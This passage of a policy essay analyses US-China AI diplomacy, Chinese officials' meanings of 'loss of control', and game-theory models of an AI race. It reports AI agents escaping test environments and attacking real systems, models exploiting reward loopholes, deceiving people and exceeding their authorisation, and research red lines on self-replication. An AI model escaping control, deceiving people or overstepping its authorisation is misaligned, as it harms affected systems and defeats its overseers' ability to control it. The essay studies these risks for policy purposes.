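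The sceptics are clearly right that the United States gave up nothing, since it had made the same promise two years earlier. They may be wrong about China, because it is odd that Beijing took so long to agree if it was giving up nothing. RSIS cites an estimate that China had about 500 warheads in January 2024, compared with 3,708 in the American arsenal. A country with a smaller force has more reason to fear losing it in a surprise attack before its leaders can respond, so it might find an automatic response attractive. If Chinese planners reasoned this way, Beijing gave up an option that it valued. But Beijing may have delayed because it disliked texts that other governments had drafted, or because it was saving its agreement for a meeting between presidents. Lima would be a better precedent if China did give up an option it valued, but there is no public evidence that it did.

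The two governments showed in Lima that they could publish the same commitment, but there is little sign that this precedent helped bring about further talks. Sullivan said in Lima that he had no assurance that Trump would carry anything forward. He later recalled that he urged the incoming team to continue the dialogue and that they "didn't seem particularly interested". Official talks on AI lapsed, and the Los Angeles Times attributes the renewed interest of spring 2026 to alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos model.

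### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, three days after Washington further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The next day Bessent reported an agreement that was apparently much broader than the Lima agreement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him telling CNBC that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes.

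In the same interview Bessent gave two narrower versions, saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A ship's defences might shoot down an incoming missile before any sailor could react. The broad version seems to forbid this because it is a military decision, but the narrow versions probably allow it because one interception is hardly a major operation. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word the two governments used in Lima, because a person who switches on an autonomous weapon is involved in whatever it does hours later.

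The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), relies on Xinhua and doesn't mention military decisions. It reports that Xi urged the two countries to work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", but it doesn't claim that Trump agreed. Xi had used nearly the same words in Washington two months earlier, as the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) records, so the remark is not evidence of a new understanding.

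| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, as Bessent reported it | Shenzhen, as Xinhua reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should people keep? | Control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Involvement in military decisions, or only in major ones | Control over AI in general |
| Who accepted it? | Both presidents | Both presidents | Xi, who proposed it |
| Where do the words appear? | In both governments' summaries | In a television interview | In reports of Xi's remarks |
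| Does it cover AI that escapes its developers? | No | No | Yes, if taken literally |

VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) describes a written declaration from the same day in which China, Russia and the United States repeated the Reagan–Gorbachev statement on nuclear war and promised dialogue on nuclear risks.

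Xi may have agreed to Bessent's version in private and preferred not to announce it, or Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi about human control into a specific one about military decisions. China's silence is a reason not to treat the understanding as firm, because Beijing did publish its sentence on nuclear weapons in 2024, but it doesn't disprove Bessent's account. Any such rule would also have to bind the armed forces, which Bessent, as Treasury secretary, does not oversee. The Shenzhen understanding is wider in scope than Lima but much weaker as a commitment.

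Trump described the outcome more loosely. KJZZ reports that he justified the joint guardrails by saying that the technology "may be too super". Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (The Epoch Times, 2026) reports that he told Fox News he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if these would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". On the day of the meeting, he had rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

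Bessent said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Cui Fan, an economist at a university in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seemed to want the two countries to manage risks together while it kept its technological advantage. A rule about military decisions fits this aim well because it limits how armed forces may use AI but leaves developers free to make it more powerful, which is a large part of the problem for people who worry about loss of control.

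According to TechRadar, the two governments still had to decide in late November which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. The White House did not answer The Epoch Times' request for more detail. Frudd also reports that Pete Hegseth, who leads the Pentagon, announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Such a command could keep people in charge of major operations, but its officers would need to know which operations count as major. Two Senate bills from June that aim to preserve human judgement in warfare have not passed. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, where they could put the understanding in writing.

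## What Chinese officials mean by loss of control

In Shenzhen, Xi urged that AI always remain under human control, and Chinese officials have used similar words for years. Those words support premise 3, that rival governments can come to see the danger, only if the officials mean that an AI system might escape the control of the people who run it. They could instead mean political control, which China's ruling party also wants over newspapers, universities and private companies.

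### The Chinese words

The Chinese word *ānquán* (安全) covers both safety and security. English speakers tend to use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against enemies, so translators have to choose between them, and their choices vary. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) translates *ānquán* as "safe" where Xi wants AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The English text of his July 2026 speech translates it as "secure" where he wants AI to be "secure and controllable". An American who reads about "AI safety" in a Chinese document may think of misaligned systems when the writer was thinking of foreign hackers.

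The Chinese word usually translated as "loss of control" is *shīkòng* (失控). It can also describe a skidding car or an epidemic, so it doesn't specify who has lost control, or how. Its opposite is *kěkòng* (可控), "controllable", which officials often pair with *ānquán* (安全), "safe" or "secure". They have long used that pair to describe computer equipment that China can use without depending on foreign suppliers. "Controllable" AI can therefore mean AI that people can stop, but also AI that China can keep using if Washington tries to cut it off.

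An official who worries about AI and control may have any of these dangers in mind:

- Escape: an AI system gets away from the people who run it.
- Regulatory lag: AI changes or spreads faster than officials can write and enforce rules for it.
- Political threat: AI weakens the Communist Party's hold on power, usually because people use it against the Party.

Suppose a Chinese company releases an AI agent. If the agent copies itself to foreign servers and the company can't delete the copies, the agent has escaped. If 50 million people install it before anyone has decided who is liable for its mistakes, regulators have fallen behind. If dissidents use it to write and spread banned articles, the Party faces a political threat, even though the agent is doing what its users want.

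The shared-threat argument applies only to loss of control in the sense of AI escaping human control. Regulatory lag can make an escape more likely, but each government can work on that at home. The political threat is the least likely to be shared, because the United States would not regard a freer flow of information in China as a catastrophe.

Officials usually call the political threat a matter of "political security" (政治安全) rather than *shīkòng*. The State Council Information Office's white paper on national security, *新时代的中国国家安全* (2025), has a heading that calls for putting political security first. Its chapter on what security work protects begins with the Party's ruling position and ends with the safety of emerging fields.

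### Official texts from 2023 to July 2026

Chinese diplomats were describing AI in terms of escape before most of the events in this history. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that the world must prevent AI from becoming "a runaway wild horse" and that people should be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". A stop button matters most if a system might keep running when its operators want it to stop, so Zhang was probably thinking at least partly of escape. His remarks appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction.

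Three months later, the Cyberspace Administration of China published the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), Beijing's main proposal to other governments. It refers to "unpredictable risks" and calls for equal emphasis on development and security. The Chinese text, available on Secrss, also calls on countries to keep making AI safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer. Greater controllability could protect against escape, but the initiative is more explicit about politics. It opposes using a technological advantage to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' "social systems". The initiative therefore covers all three dangers loosely, and the political threat it describes comes from foreign states.

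The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, addressed domestic risks in its 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework, which it revised in 2025. Asia Growth Partners' *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a consultancy's overview of the first version, describes a scheme for managing risk from design to maintenance. Some of the risks come from the technology itself, such as bias, tampering and models whose reasoning nobody can interpret. Others come from training data, supply chains or the way people use AI. Poor interpretability is relevant to escape, since operators can't reliably predict a system they don't understand. But escape is at most one hazard among many, and most of the others are ordinary work for a regulator, so the framework best fits the regulatory lag meaning of loss of control.

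Premier Li Qiang said in July 2025 that people should always control AI, a remark that is even harder to classify. The government published only a summary of the speech, and Concordia AI found its main messages very similar to those of Li's speech a year earlier. The conference where he spoke also issued an action plan, which proposed emergency response, shared testing platforms and a global system for exchanging information about threats. A government would want all of these whether it feared hackers or AI escaping human control. Concordia AI also noted that the plan identified no government body to carry it out.

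Xi went further at the same conference a year later, on 17 July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) asked, "How to get along with thinking machines?" In a passage that MIRI quotes, he said that because AI was advancing so fast, governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also listed keeping AI under human control as a separate aim from preventing abuse and malicious use, which suggests that by control he meant more than stopping criminals.

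Xi was therefore probably talking about AI escaping human control, though his emphasis on speed suggests he also meant regulation falling behind the technology. He spoke four days before OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in, the best example of loss of control, so he could not have had that example in mind unless he had private information.

In the same speech Xi encouraged open source, in which developers publish their models for others to download and modify. This can make loss of control harder to prevent, because a company cannot recall a model once others have copies of it. Open source also benefits China, including by giving it influence in countries that can't afford American models. Xi didn't say in the speech whether promoting open source or preventing loss of control should take priority when they conflict.

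### What officials said after the American incidents

On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, deputy head of the Cyberspace Administration's cybersecurity coordination bureau, gave the clearest official warning about escape. At a press conference covered in Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), Wang warned of an "extreme loss-of-control risk", citing recent reports from several large technology companies that agents had broken out of their test environments and attacked real systems. Wang used the word *shīkòng* for these incidents and listed misuse separately. Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety have described the same danger in much the same terms.

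But the last of Wang's five risks was "technological hegemony". Wang accused unnamed countries of imposing export controls and fabricating test reports to smear other countries' models. An official who believes this could easily dismiss American researchers' report that China's Kimi K3 had escaped a British testing environment. Wang's examples of escape support premise 1, but an official could accept them and conclude only that American companies are careless.

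A week later, the Communist Party's main newspaper, People's Daily, offered a different picture in *读懂人工智能的“千里马之喻”* (2026). The article discussed a metaphor from Xi's July speech, which compared AI to a *qiānlǐmǎ*, a legendary horse that can run a thousand *li* (about 500 kilometres) in a day. Gu Yekai wrote that AI has no will of its own, and that whether it does good or harm depends on who uses it, how and for what. But Gu also warned that without reins AI could become a wild horse beyond human control, and that regulation must follow wherever it runs.

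Gu's account likens loss of control to a horse bolting because its rider has been negligent. This is close to describing regulatory lag, and it makes the problem seem easier than many AI researchers think it is. They worry that a developer might follow every rule and still fail to control a sufficiently capable system, because nobody yet knows how. An official who accepts Gu's account would sensibly try to supervise companies better, but would see less need for research shared with a rival.

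The most careful Chinese discussion of the incidents came in late October from Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. In Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026), Hu wrote that the incidents do not prove that AI is generally out of control, let alone conscious, and preferred the phrase "behaviour that crosses boundaries" (行为越界). Some of the tests were run without the safeguards that protect ordinary users, so the results do not directly show the risk in everyday use. But a model can do real harm by deceiving people even if it has nothing like a human intention to deceive.

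Hu's explanation is technical. If developers reward a model for finishing tasks without checking how, they teach it to exploit loopholes. Telling a model not to go online is no substitute for disconnecting it from the network. A model may also recognise that an action is risky and take it anyway.

CAICT also ran its own versions of the tests and found that, under particular conditions, some frontier models went beyond their authorisation and attacked real systems. Hu didn't identify the models, so the results don't show whether Chinese ones behaved this way. The results still give officials in Beijing evidence for premise 1 that doesn't depend on trusting an American company.

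### The hard case of Chen Yixin

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security and top intelligence official, published an article about AI on 13 September 2026, eleven days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Washington. It appeared in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine that the Cyberspace Administration manages, under a title about building a strong "*ānquán* barrier" for AI, according to Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026).

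Foreign journalists disagreed about what Chen had said. The Los Angeles Times reported a warning that "runaway AI capabilities" could threaten Communist Party control. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) emphasised hostile use of AI and found that Chen saw the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty and foreign threats. A New York Times report, published in Spanish by Infobae, did the same and contrasted his concerns with the American debate about AI escaping human control.

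The text favours Bloomberg and the New York Times. Chen lists six risks, which appear in Chinese in JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026).

| Chen's risk | Who or what causes the harm? | Which danger is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | "Hostile forces" who spread deepfakes and rumours | Political threat, through misuse |
| Cyberattacks | States and groups that use AI to find and exploit weaknesses | Misuse |
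| Spying and leaks | Foreign intelligence agencies, careless users, insecure agent software | Misuse and poor security |
| Unequal development | Countries that restrict exports and monopolise standards | Rivalry between states |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, corrupted data, laws that fall behind | Regulatory lag |
| Warfare | Armed forces that use AI to find and strike targets | Military competition |

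None of the six items on the list is about an AI escaping, and the word *shīkòng* does not appear there. Chen comes closest when he writes that cyber conflict is entering a fully automated stage of "AI against AI", but the attackers he describes are still states and organisations that chose to attack. He also warns about popular open-source agents, but his concern is that an outsider could take over a user's device through them.

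Chen's six risks do not include agents that attack without orders, and the omission is unlikely to be an accident. He cites two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of how powerful AI hacking has become. OpenAI had already admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in, and Wang had spoken about such incidents less than two weeks earlier.

Chen's remedies follow from the risks he listed. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, he called for Party leadership, a platform for supervising AI safety, earlier warning of risks, Chinese-made chips and software, stronger laws and more international cooperation. The platform and early warning might also catch a system escaping human control, but Party leadership and domestic chips would do little to stop it.

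The Los Angeles Times may have used "runaway" loosely, to describe capabilities that are growing very fast. The newspaper also quoted an unnamed American official who thought the article accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government about the growing risks. The official may be right, but the quote doesn't establish which risks the government has in mind. Part of the confusion is that "loss of control" in English can mean people losing control of AI or the Party losing control of China. An American negotiator who relied on the newspaper's summary might prepare to discuss misaligned agents and find that Chinese officials wanted to discuss deepfakes and chip exports, similar to what happened in Geneva in 2024.

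Chen's article is still weak evidence that Beijing as a whole ignores the risk of AI escaping human control. His ministry exists to find foreign spies and protect the Party, and he uses *ānquán* very broadly. His earlier article, *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, counts Hong Kong's 2020 national security law among the achievements of the past decade. A minister with this job would probably write about hostile forces whatever China's scientists believed.

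Some also argue that the Party's fear for its own power should make it unusually alert to AI escaping human control. An AI agent that spread political rumours without anyone's instructions would be both a political threat and a loss of control, and the police would have nobody to arrest. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, accepted in the Los Angeles Times that the Party would dislike an uncontrollable AI that undermined its rule, but he thought it "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing would therefore want a negotiated, international solution. He is right that this conclusion needs its own evidence, because a government can respond to such a fear by supervising its companies more tightly, without giving a rival any say.

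### Rival readings of Beijing's sincerity

MIRI's memo gives the most hopeful reading of statements by Chinese officials and scientists, which it collects as evidence that China wants to coordinate on the problem of AI. Besides Xi and Zhang, it quotes vice premier Ding Xuexiang, who warned at Davos in January 2025 that "reckless competition" among countries could lead to an obvious but neglected disaster. Ding's words matter because he blamed the race, which Chinese leaders rarely do when they discuss AI.

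The memo is a useful collection of quotations, but its assessment is one-sided. MIRI selected promising signals, as the memo's title indicates, and published it in July, before Chen's article. Several of the quotations don't concern escape. Li Qiang, for example, calls for a global governance framework, which China would also want for the influence it could bring. Other quotations come from scientists such as Zeng Yi, who explicitly worries about human extinction but doesn't speak for the government.

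Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution makes a more limited claim. He told the Los Angeles Times that China was "growing more concerned with so-called loss of control over AI", was watching American incidents closely, and was mentioning the subject more often in official speeches and documents. Wang's press conference and Hu's article support this claim. It doesn't depend on Chen's article, which Chan interpreted in the New York Times as a warning about deepfakes and new kinds of cyberattack.

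The concern is not entirely new, since Zhang was already comparing the problem to wild horses in 2023. In 2026, Xi used the phrase himself, and officials began to cite actual incidents instead of speaking in metaphors. Citing incidents is better evidence of concern than how often officials use the phrase, because they repeat a leader's phrases whether or not they have thought about them.

Chan also said that China seemed more willing to discuss an agreement as it fell behind its American competitors. This complicates his argument, because a country that is behind gains from any agreement that slows the leader and would have reason to stress the danger even if it didn't believe in it. Washington, as the leader, would have reason to play down the danger even if it did believe in it. Neither government can easily prove that its view of the danger doesn't depend on its position in the race.

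Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, was much more sceptical. He told the New York Times that Beijing saw AI safety in terms of rivalry, not as a shared humanitarian mission, and would never trade political security or control over data for an international safety agreement. This is an accurate reading of Chen but too strong for the whole government, because Wang and Hu were describing a technical danger that would exist without any rival.

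Gao and Chan may both be right. Like Soviet leaders after the false alarm of 1979, Chinese officials can fear an American accident and also see an opportunity to criticise Americans for it. Premise 3 depends on whether they would recognise the same danger in a Chinese system, and they have said much less about that publicly.

The Los Angeles Times reported that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson accused Washington the same week of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The newspaper presented this as a response to the American debate over AI safety, which had begun with a researcher's warning about AI. If the ministry was dismissing fear of AI itself, its position would contradict Xi's and suggest that Chinese officials are not really concerned.

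The New York Times reported that a journalist had asked the spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, whether China's AI industry threatened the United States. Guo replied that "threat narratives" and malicious competition would make it harder for countries to regulate AI together. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just called for democracies to keep their lead over China and supported restrictions on chip sales. If both newspapers were describing the same reply, as seems likely, Guo was objecting to the claim that China is dangerous, not to the claim that AI is. His remark is then no evidence that Beijing dismisses the risk of AI escaping human control. But it does show how officials in Beijing stop listening to an American warning about AI when the person giving it also wants to hold China back.

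Experts who follow the diplomacy closely are divided too. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private discussion held six days after Xi's speech. Some participants thought that Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously only once they saw evidence of artificial general intelligence. Others thought that recent American actions and new models had already begun to change the policymakers' minds.

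The summits divided the two countries. In Shanghai, 29 countries, none of them Western, signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Some participants called it an exercise in optics. Meanwhile, the United States was recruiting countries for Pax Silica, its own group for securing supplies of chips and minerals, which had reached 24 signatories. Neither group's main purpose is to address loss of control. A Chinese official who became convinced of the danger could work through the new organization but would not meet Americans there.

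### Conduct that would count as evidence

Officials can talk about loss of control for several reasons, so their actions are a better guide to what they believe. The most informative actions are those a government would have no reason to take if it worried only about hackers, dissidents or foreign chips.

Most of China's existing rules fail this test, because the Party would want them even if AI systems never did anything their operators hadn't asked for. The rules do show that Beijing is willing to restrict its AI companies, and complying takes those companies time and money. Gu's article lists laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, interim measures on generative AI, and recent guidance on AI agents. The interim measures of 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the public to keep its output in line with "core socialist values", and many must first pass a security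 assessment. The Los Angeles Times observes that China already had a process for reviewing advanced models before release when the Trump administration was only beginning to accept the idea.

The measures also exclude systems that a company has not offered to the public. These rules would therefore not cover a Chinese company whose unreleased models caused an accident like the Hugging Face break-in. Hu acknowledged the problem and wrote that China still needed better ways to evaluate the research and testing stage, dangerous autonomous abilities and systems already in use.

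Some signs point to a more specific concern. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe noted that Chinese AI law now includes the risk categories of the international AI safety reports, including malfunctions as well as misuse. Those reports class loss of control as a malfunction. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a framework with red lines for self-replication, deception and uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, and tested 18 leading models against it. An official from the state planning commission had praised the lab's approach to safety. A test for self-replication would not help catch dissidents, so the framework is better evidence of this concern than the rules on content are. However, the framework comes from researchers, and following it is voluntary. By July 2025, 22 companies had signed China's separate safety commitments, but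 they had disclosed only fairly generic information about what they were doing.

Hu's recommendations suggest what a more serious policy would include. Independent testers would examine highly autonomous models before release, and again after any major update or new access to tools. Companies would report incidents, and a person would have to confirm operations that involve money, important data or industrial equipment. If Beijing made these rules binding and applied them to unreleased models inside laboratories, it would be regulating escape in particular.

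Chinese regulators would show even more convincingly that they take loss of control seriously if they held back a Chinese model because it had evaded its developers' controls, while an American competitor was already on sale. A government that regarded loss of control as a talking point would not accept that disadvantage. Such a decision might be hard to see from abroad, since regulators could delay a model without explaining why, and the company would have little interest in publicising the reason.

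Beijing could also investigate an escape by a Chinese system and publish what it found. The report about Kimi K3 gives it an opportunity. Regulators could ask Moonshot AI for its records, have CAICT repeat the test and release the results, including any that embarrassed the company. They would not have to accept the American researchers' account or reveal how the model works. So far Chinese officials have illustrated the danger mainly with American accidents, which carries no risk for them.

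## Why rivals may not act on a threat they share

Suppose officials in Washington and Beijing all came to believe that an AI system could escape its makers' control and harm both countries. According to Premise 4, this belief would give them sufficient reason to cooperate while they compete. The premise could be false if the governments think the danger is real but too small to justify giving up an advantage, or if they think it is large but expect the other side to race anyway. A simple game helps distinguish these two possibilities.

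### A game with two states

Two states each choose whether to race towards more powerful AI or to hold back. Their payoffs, in arbitrary units, are:

- If both hold back, each gains 2.
- If only one races, it gains 10 and the other loses 10.
- If both race, neither gets ahead and each ends with 0.
- If anyone loses control of AI, each state loses 100 and the other payoffs no longer count.

Nobody loses control if neither state races. The chance of losing control is *q* if one state races and *p* if both do.

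Suppose a government puts *q* at 2% and *p* at 5%. If it races alone, it sees a 98% chance of gaining 10 and a 2% chance of losing 100, for an average of 9.8 − 2 = 7.8. A more worried government, which puts *q* at 10% and *p* at 15%, expects an average of 9 − 10 = −1 from racing alone. The table gives a state's average payoff in each situation.

| What happens | Low-risk figures (*q* = 2%, *p* = 5%) | High-risk figures (*q* = 10%, *p* = 15%) |
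|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2 | 2 |
| This state races alone | 7.8 | −1 |
| Both race | −5 | −15 |
| This state holds back alone | −11.8 | −19 |

On the low-risk figures, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Racing yields 7.8 instead of 2 if the rival holds back, and −5 instead of −11.8 if the rival races. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both states race and get −5 each, although each would get 2 if both held back. Both governments believe they could lose control of AI, but they accept a one-in-twenty chance of a disaster ten times as bad as losing the race, because each would gain by racing even if the other held back.

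On the high-risk figures, a state does better to hold back if its rival holds back (2 versus −1) and to race if its rival races (−15 versus −19). This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does. An agreement to hold back could last, because neither side would gain by breaking it first.

Racing alone is worth 10 − 110*q*, which falls to 2 when *q* is 8/110, or about 7.3%. Below that point, a government can accept that loss of control is possible and would hurt everyone, yet still want to race against a rival who has stopped. Premise 4 therefore requires governments to think the danger is large.

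Advocates could object that a loss of 100 is far too small to represent human extinction. If the loss were 1,000, the turning point would drop to about 0.8%, and even a government that believed the low-risk percentages would hold back whatever its rival did. The objection is fair if officials agree that extinction is a hundred times worse than defeat, but a government that expected defeat to end its own rule might see little difference between the two.

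### When the two sides believe different things

Two real governments are unlikely to believe the same figures. Suppose Washington believes the low-risk figures and Beijing believes the high-risk ones. Washington races because it expects to do better by racing whatever Beijing does. Beijing would prefer that both hold back, but if it knows what Washington believes, it expects Washington to race. Beijing then gets −15 by racing and −19 by holding back, so it races too. The result is the same if their beliefs are swapped, and one government that is sceptical of the risk is therefore enough to start a race that the other wanted to avoid.

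The worried government may race even if it isn't sure that its rival is a sceptic. On the high-risk figures, holding back is the better choice only if the chance that the rival will do the same is above four in seven, or about 57%. If scientists privately convinced both governments of those figures, premise 3 would be true, but the two could still race because each thought the other probably wasn't convinced.

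*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes the same problem among hunters. If they all stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but each may fear that another does not understand the situation, cannot resist a rabbit, or distrusts a third member of the group. When someone voices these suspicions, the others become more likely to leave, which makes the suspicions more reasonable. An American official who publicly says that China will never hold back may therefore make China less likely to hold back.

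Most formal models of the AI race give this problem too little attention. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) treat the cost of uncontrolled AI as a fact both states agree on, and leave differing beliefs to future work. They write that Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, do account for states' beliefs about the costs and about how soon such AI will arrive.

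Unequal harm can have the same effect as unequal belief. With the same high-risk percentages, one state might expect to lose only 50 if control fails, perhaps because it has better defences. Racing alone would then bring it 9 − 5 = 4, which is more than 2, so it would race whatever its rival does. The rival would still expect to lose 100 and would race in response. The turning point for the better-defended state is an expected loss of 70, below which it has no reason to keep an agreement.

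Greater fear on one side can lead both sides to hold back, but it can also let the rival exploit the more fearful side's restraint. A state that expected to lose 200 would hold back even if its rival raced, since it would get −29 by holding back and −30 by racing. A rival that expected to lose 100 would then hold back too, and both would be safe, but one that expected to lose only 50 would race and take the advantage. A government that is very frightened of AI therefore has a reason to hide how frightened it is, which makes official statements harder to interpret.

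### Telling the two doubts apart

To tell officials who doubt the danger from officials who doubt their rival, one could ask whether they would hold back if they were certain the other side would. An official who accepts the low-risk figures would answer no, and one who accepts the high-risk figures would answer yes. An official who answers no needs better evidence about AI, or a reason to care less about winning. A treaty with excellent inspections would not by itself interest this official. An official who answers yes needs evidence about the other government, and more research on misaligned models would do little for them.

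Trump appears to doubt the danger. In September 2026 he called the growing concern over AI a "hoax" and wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, according to the Los Angeles Times. Even if he were convinced that the danger was real, he might still want to win. Other American officials told the newspaper that they doubted whether anyone could enforce or verify an agreement with Beijing. Their stated doubt is about the rival, though verification is also a convenient objection for officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons.

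A government can be convinced that AI is dangerous and still race to build it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it in a way that threatens human survival. It also sees a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence if the United States doesn't, which would lead either to loss of control or to Chinese military dominance, an outcome it considers equally bad. If the United States cares above all about its own survival, it will choose the 10% risk over the 20% one. Evidence that China was going to hold back would change this choice, but better evidence that AI is dangerous might not, because it would make China's project look more dangerous as well.

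In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote an influential case for racing, called the hope of an international treaty on safety "fanciful" (quoted in the forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, 2026).

Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful because they think governments' estimate of the danger is rising. They cite open letters by scientists, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several governments set up in 2023 and 2024. In one poll, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This is reasonable evidence of what scientists and voters believe, but weaker evidence of what the people who would sign an agreement believe. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and commissioned that poll.

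### The cost of holding back alone

Jervis argued that fear of being exploited is the strongest driver of the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. In a stag hunt, where hunters must cooperate to catch the stag, a hunter who will starve without food today may chase a rabbit instead, even if he trusts his companions, while a well-fed hunter can wait to see what they do.

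In the game, the confidence a state needs in its rival depends on how much it would lose by holding back alone. On the high-risk figures, a state that would lose 10 needs to be about 57% confident that its rival will also hold back. A state that would lose only 5 needs no confidence, because even if its rival races, it gets −14.5 by holding back and −15 by racing. If defeat is as bad for a state as loss of control, so that it would lose 100, it needs to be about 97% confident, which is more than a treaty partner can usually provide.

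Both sides would therefore find it easier to hold back if coming second in the AI race were easier to bear. Secure nuclear forces that no AI could disarm might help, as might reliable access to the benefits of the other side's technology, though neither government can easily promise such access while Washington restricts chip sales. Some analysts fear that AI could find an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or shoot down every incoming missile. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the political scientist James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could defeat such attempts even by a superintelligence. If he is right, coming second is less dangerous than people who favour racing assume.

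Katzke and Futerman think the situation is already an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma, and that states should need little trust to escape it. In their payoff table, each state gets 10 if both cooperate, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With those payoffs, a state does better by cooperating if it is more than about 11% confident that its rival will cooperate too.

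The difference between 11% and 57% comes almost entirely from how unattractive they think racing alone is. They argue that a racing state faces three dangers in turn. Its rival may attack before the project is finished, it may lose control of the system, and even if it keeps control, the system may give a few people at home enough power to overthrow its democracy. They also argue that the usual case for racing makes these dangers worse. AI can give one state a decisive military advantage only if it improves too fast for rivals to keep up, and that speed leaves the least time to develop ways to control it.

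This is a good argument against people who believe that the first superintelligence will dominate the world. It is weaker against a government that expects gradual progress and wants a steady lead in weapons, science and exports, because that government would see racing as far less dangerous and as less decisive. Katzke and Futerman accept that controlling AI in general is unlikely to work, and confine their proposal to the development of superintelligence.

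Roussel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a different method. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause, and a state that wins after racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and both are fairly sure what it takes to win, each prefers a mutual pause to racing alone once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Once a catastrophe is about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses even if its rival races. Between these thresholds, the states are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. In the model, greater uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence lowers both thresholds.

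Another analysis, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) from the research organisation RAND, finds that adding growing risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. In these models, rivals have reason to stop racing if the danger is large enough, but governments cannot use the models to determine whether the real danger is that large.

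### Gaining less than the rival

We have assumed so far that each state cares only about its own payoff. States may also care about relative gains, meaning what they gain compared with a rival. Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) is a well-known statement of this view. It argues that liberal theorists, who thought international institutions could help states cooperate, had misunderstood why the lack of a common authority makes states so reluctant to do so. A state may refuse a deal that benefits it because the partner would benefit more and could use the difference against it later.

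Suppose that a state in the game counts each point of the gap between itself and its rival as worth a fifth of a point. There are two ways to do this, and they have different results on the high-risk figures:

- If the state only fears falling behind, holding back alone becomes worse (−22.6). It still prefers mutual restraint, but now needs to be about 72% confident in its rival.
- If it also values being ahead, racing alone becomes worth 2.6, which is more than the 2 it would get from mutual restraint. It will race whatever the rival does.

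Fear of falling behind makes agreement harder, and a desire to be ahead can make it impossible. In this game, loss of control also harms both states equally, so caring about the gap between them gives neither state more reason to fear it. This is a problem for the shared-threat argument, because a government that thinks mainly about its relative position cares less about a disaster the more equally it would hurt everyone.

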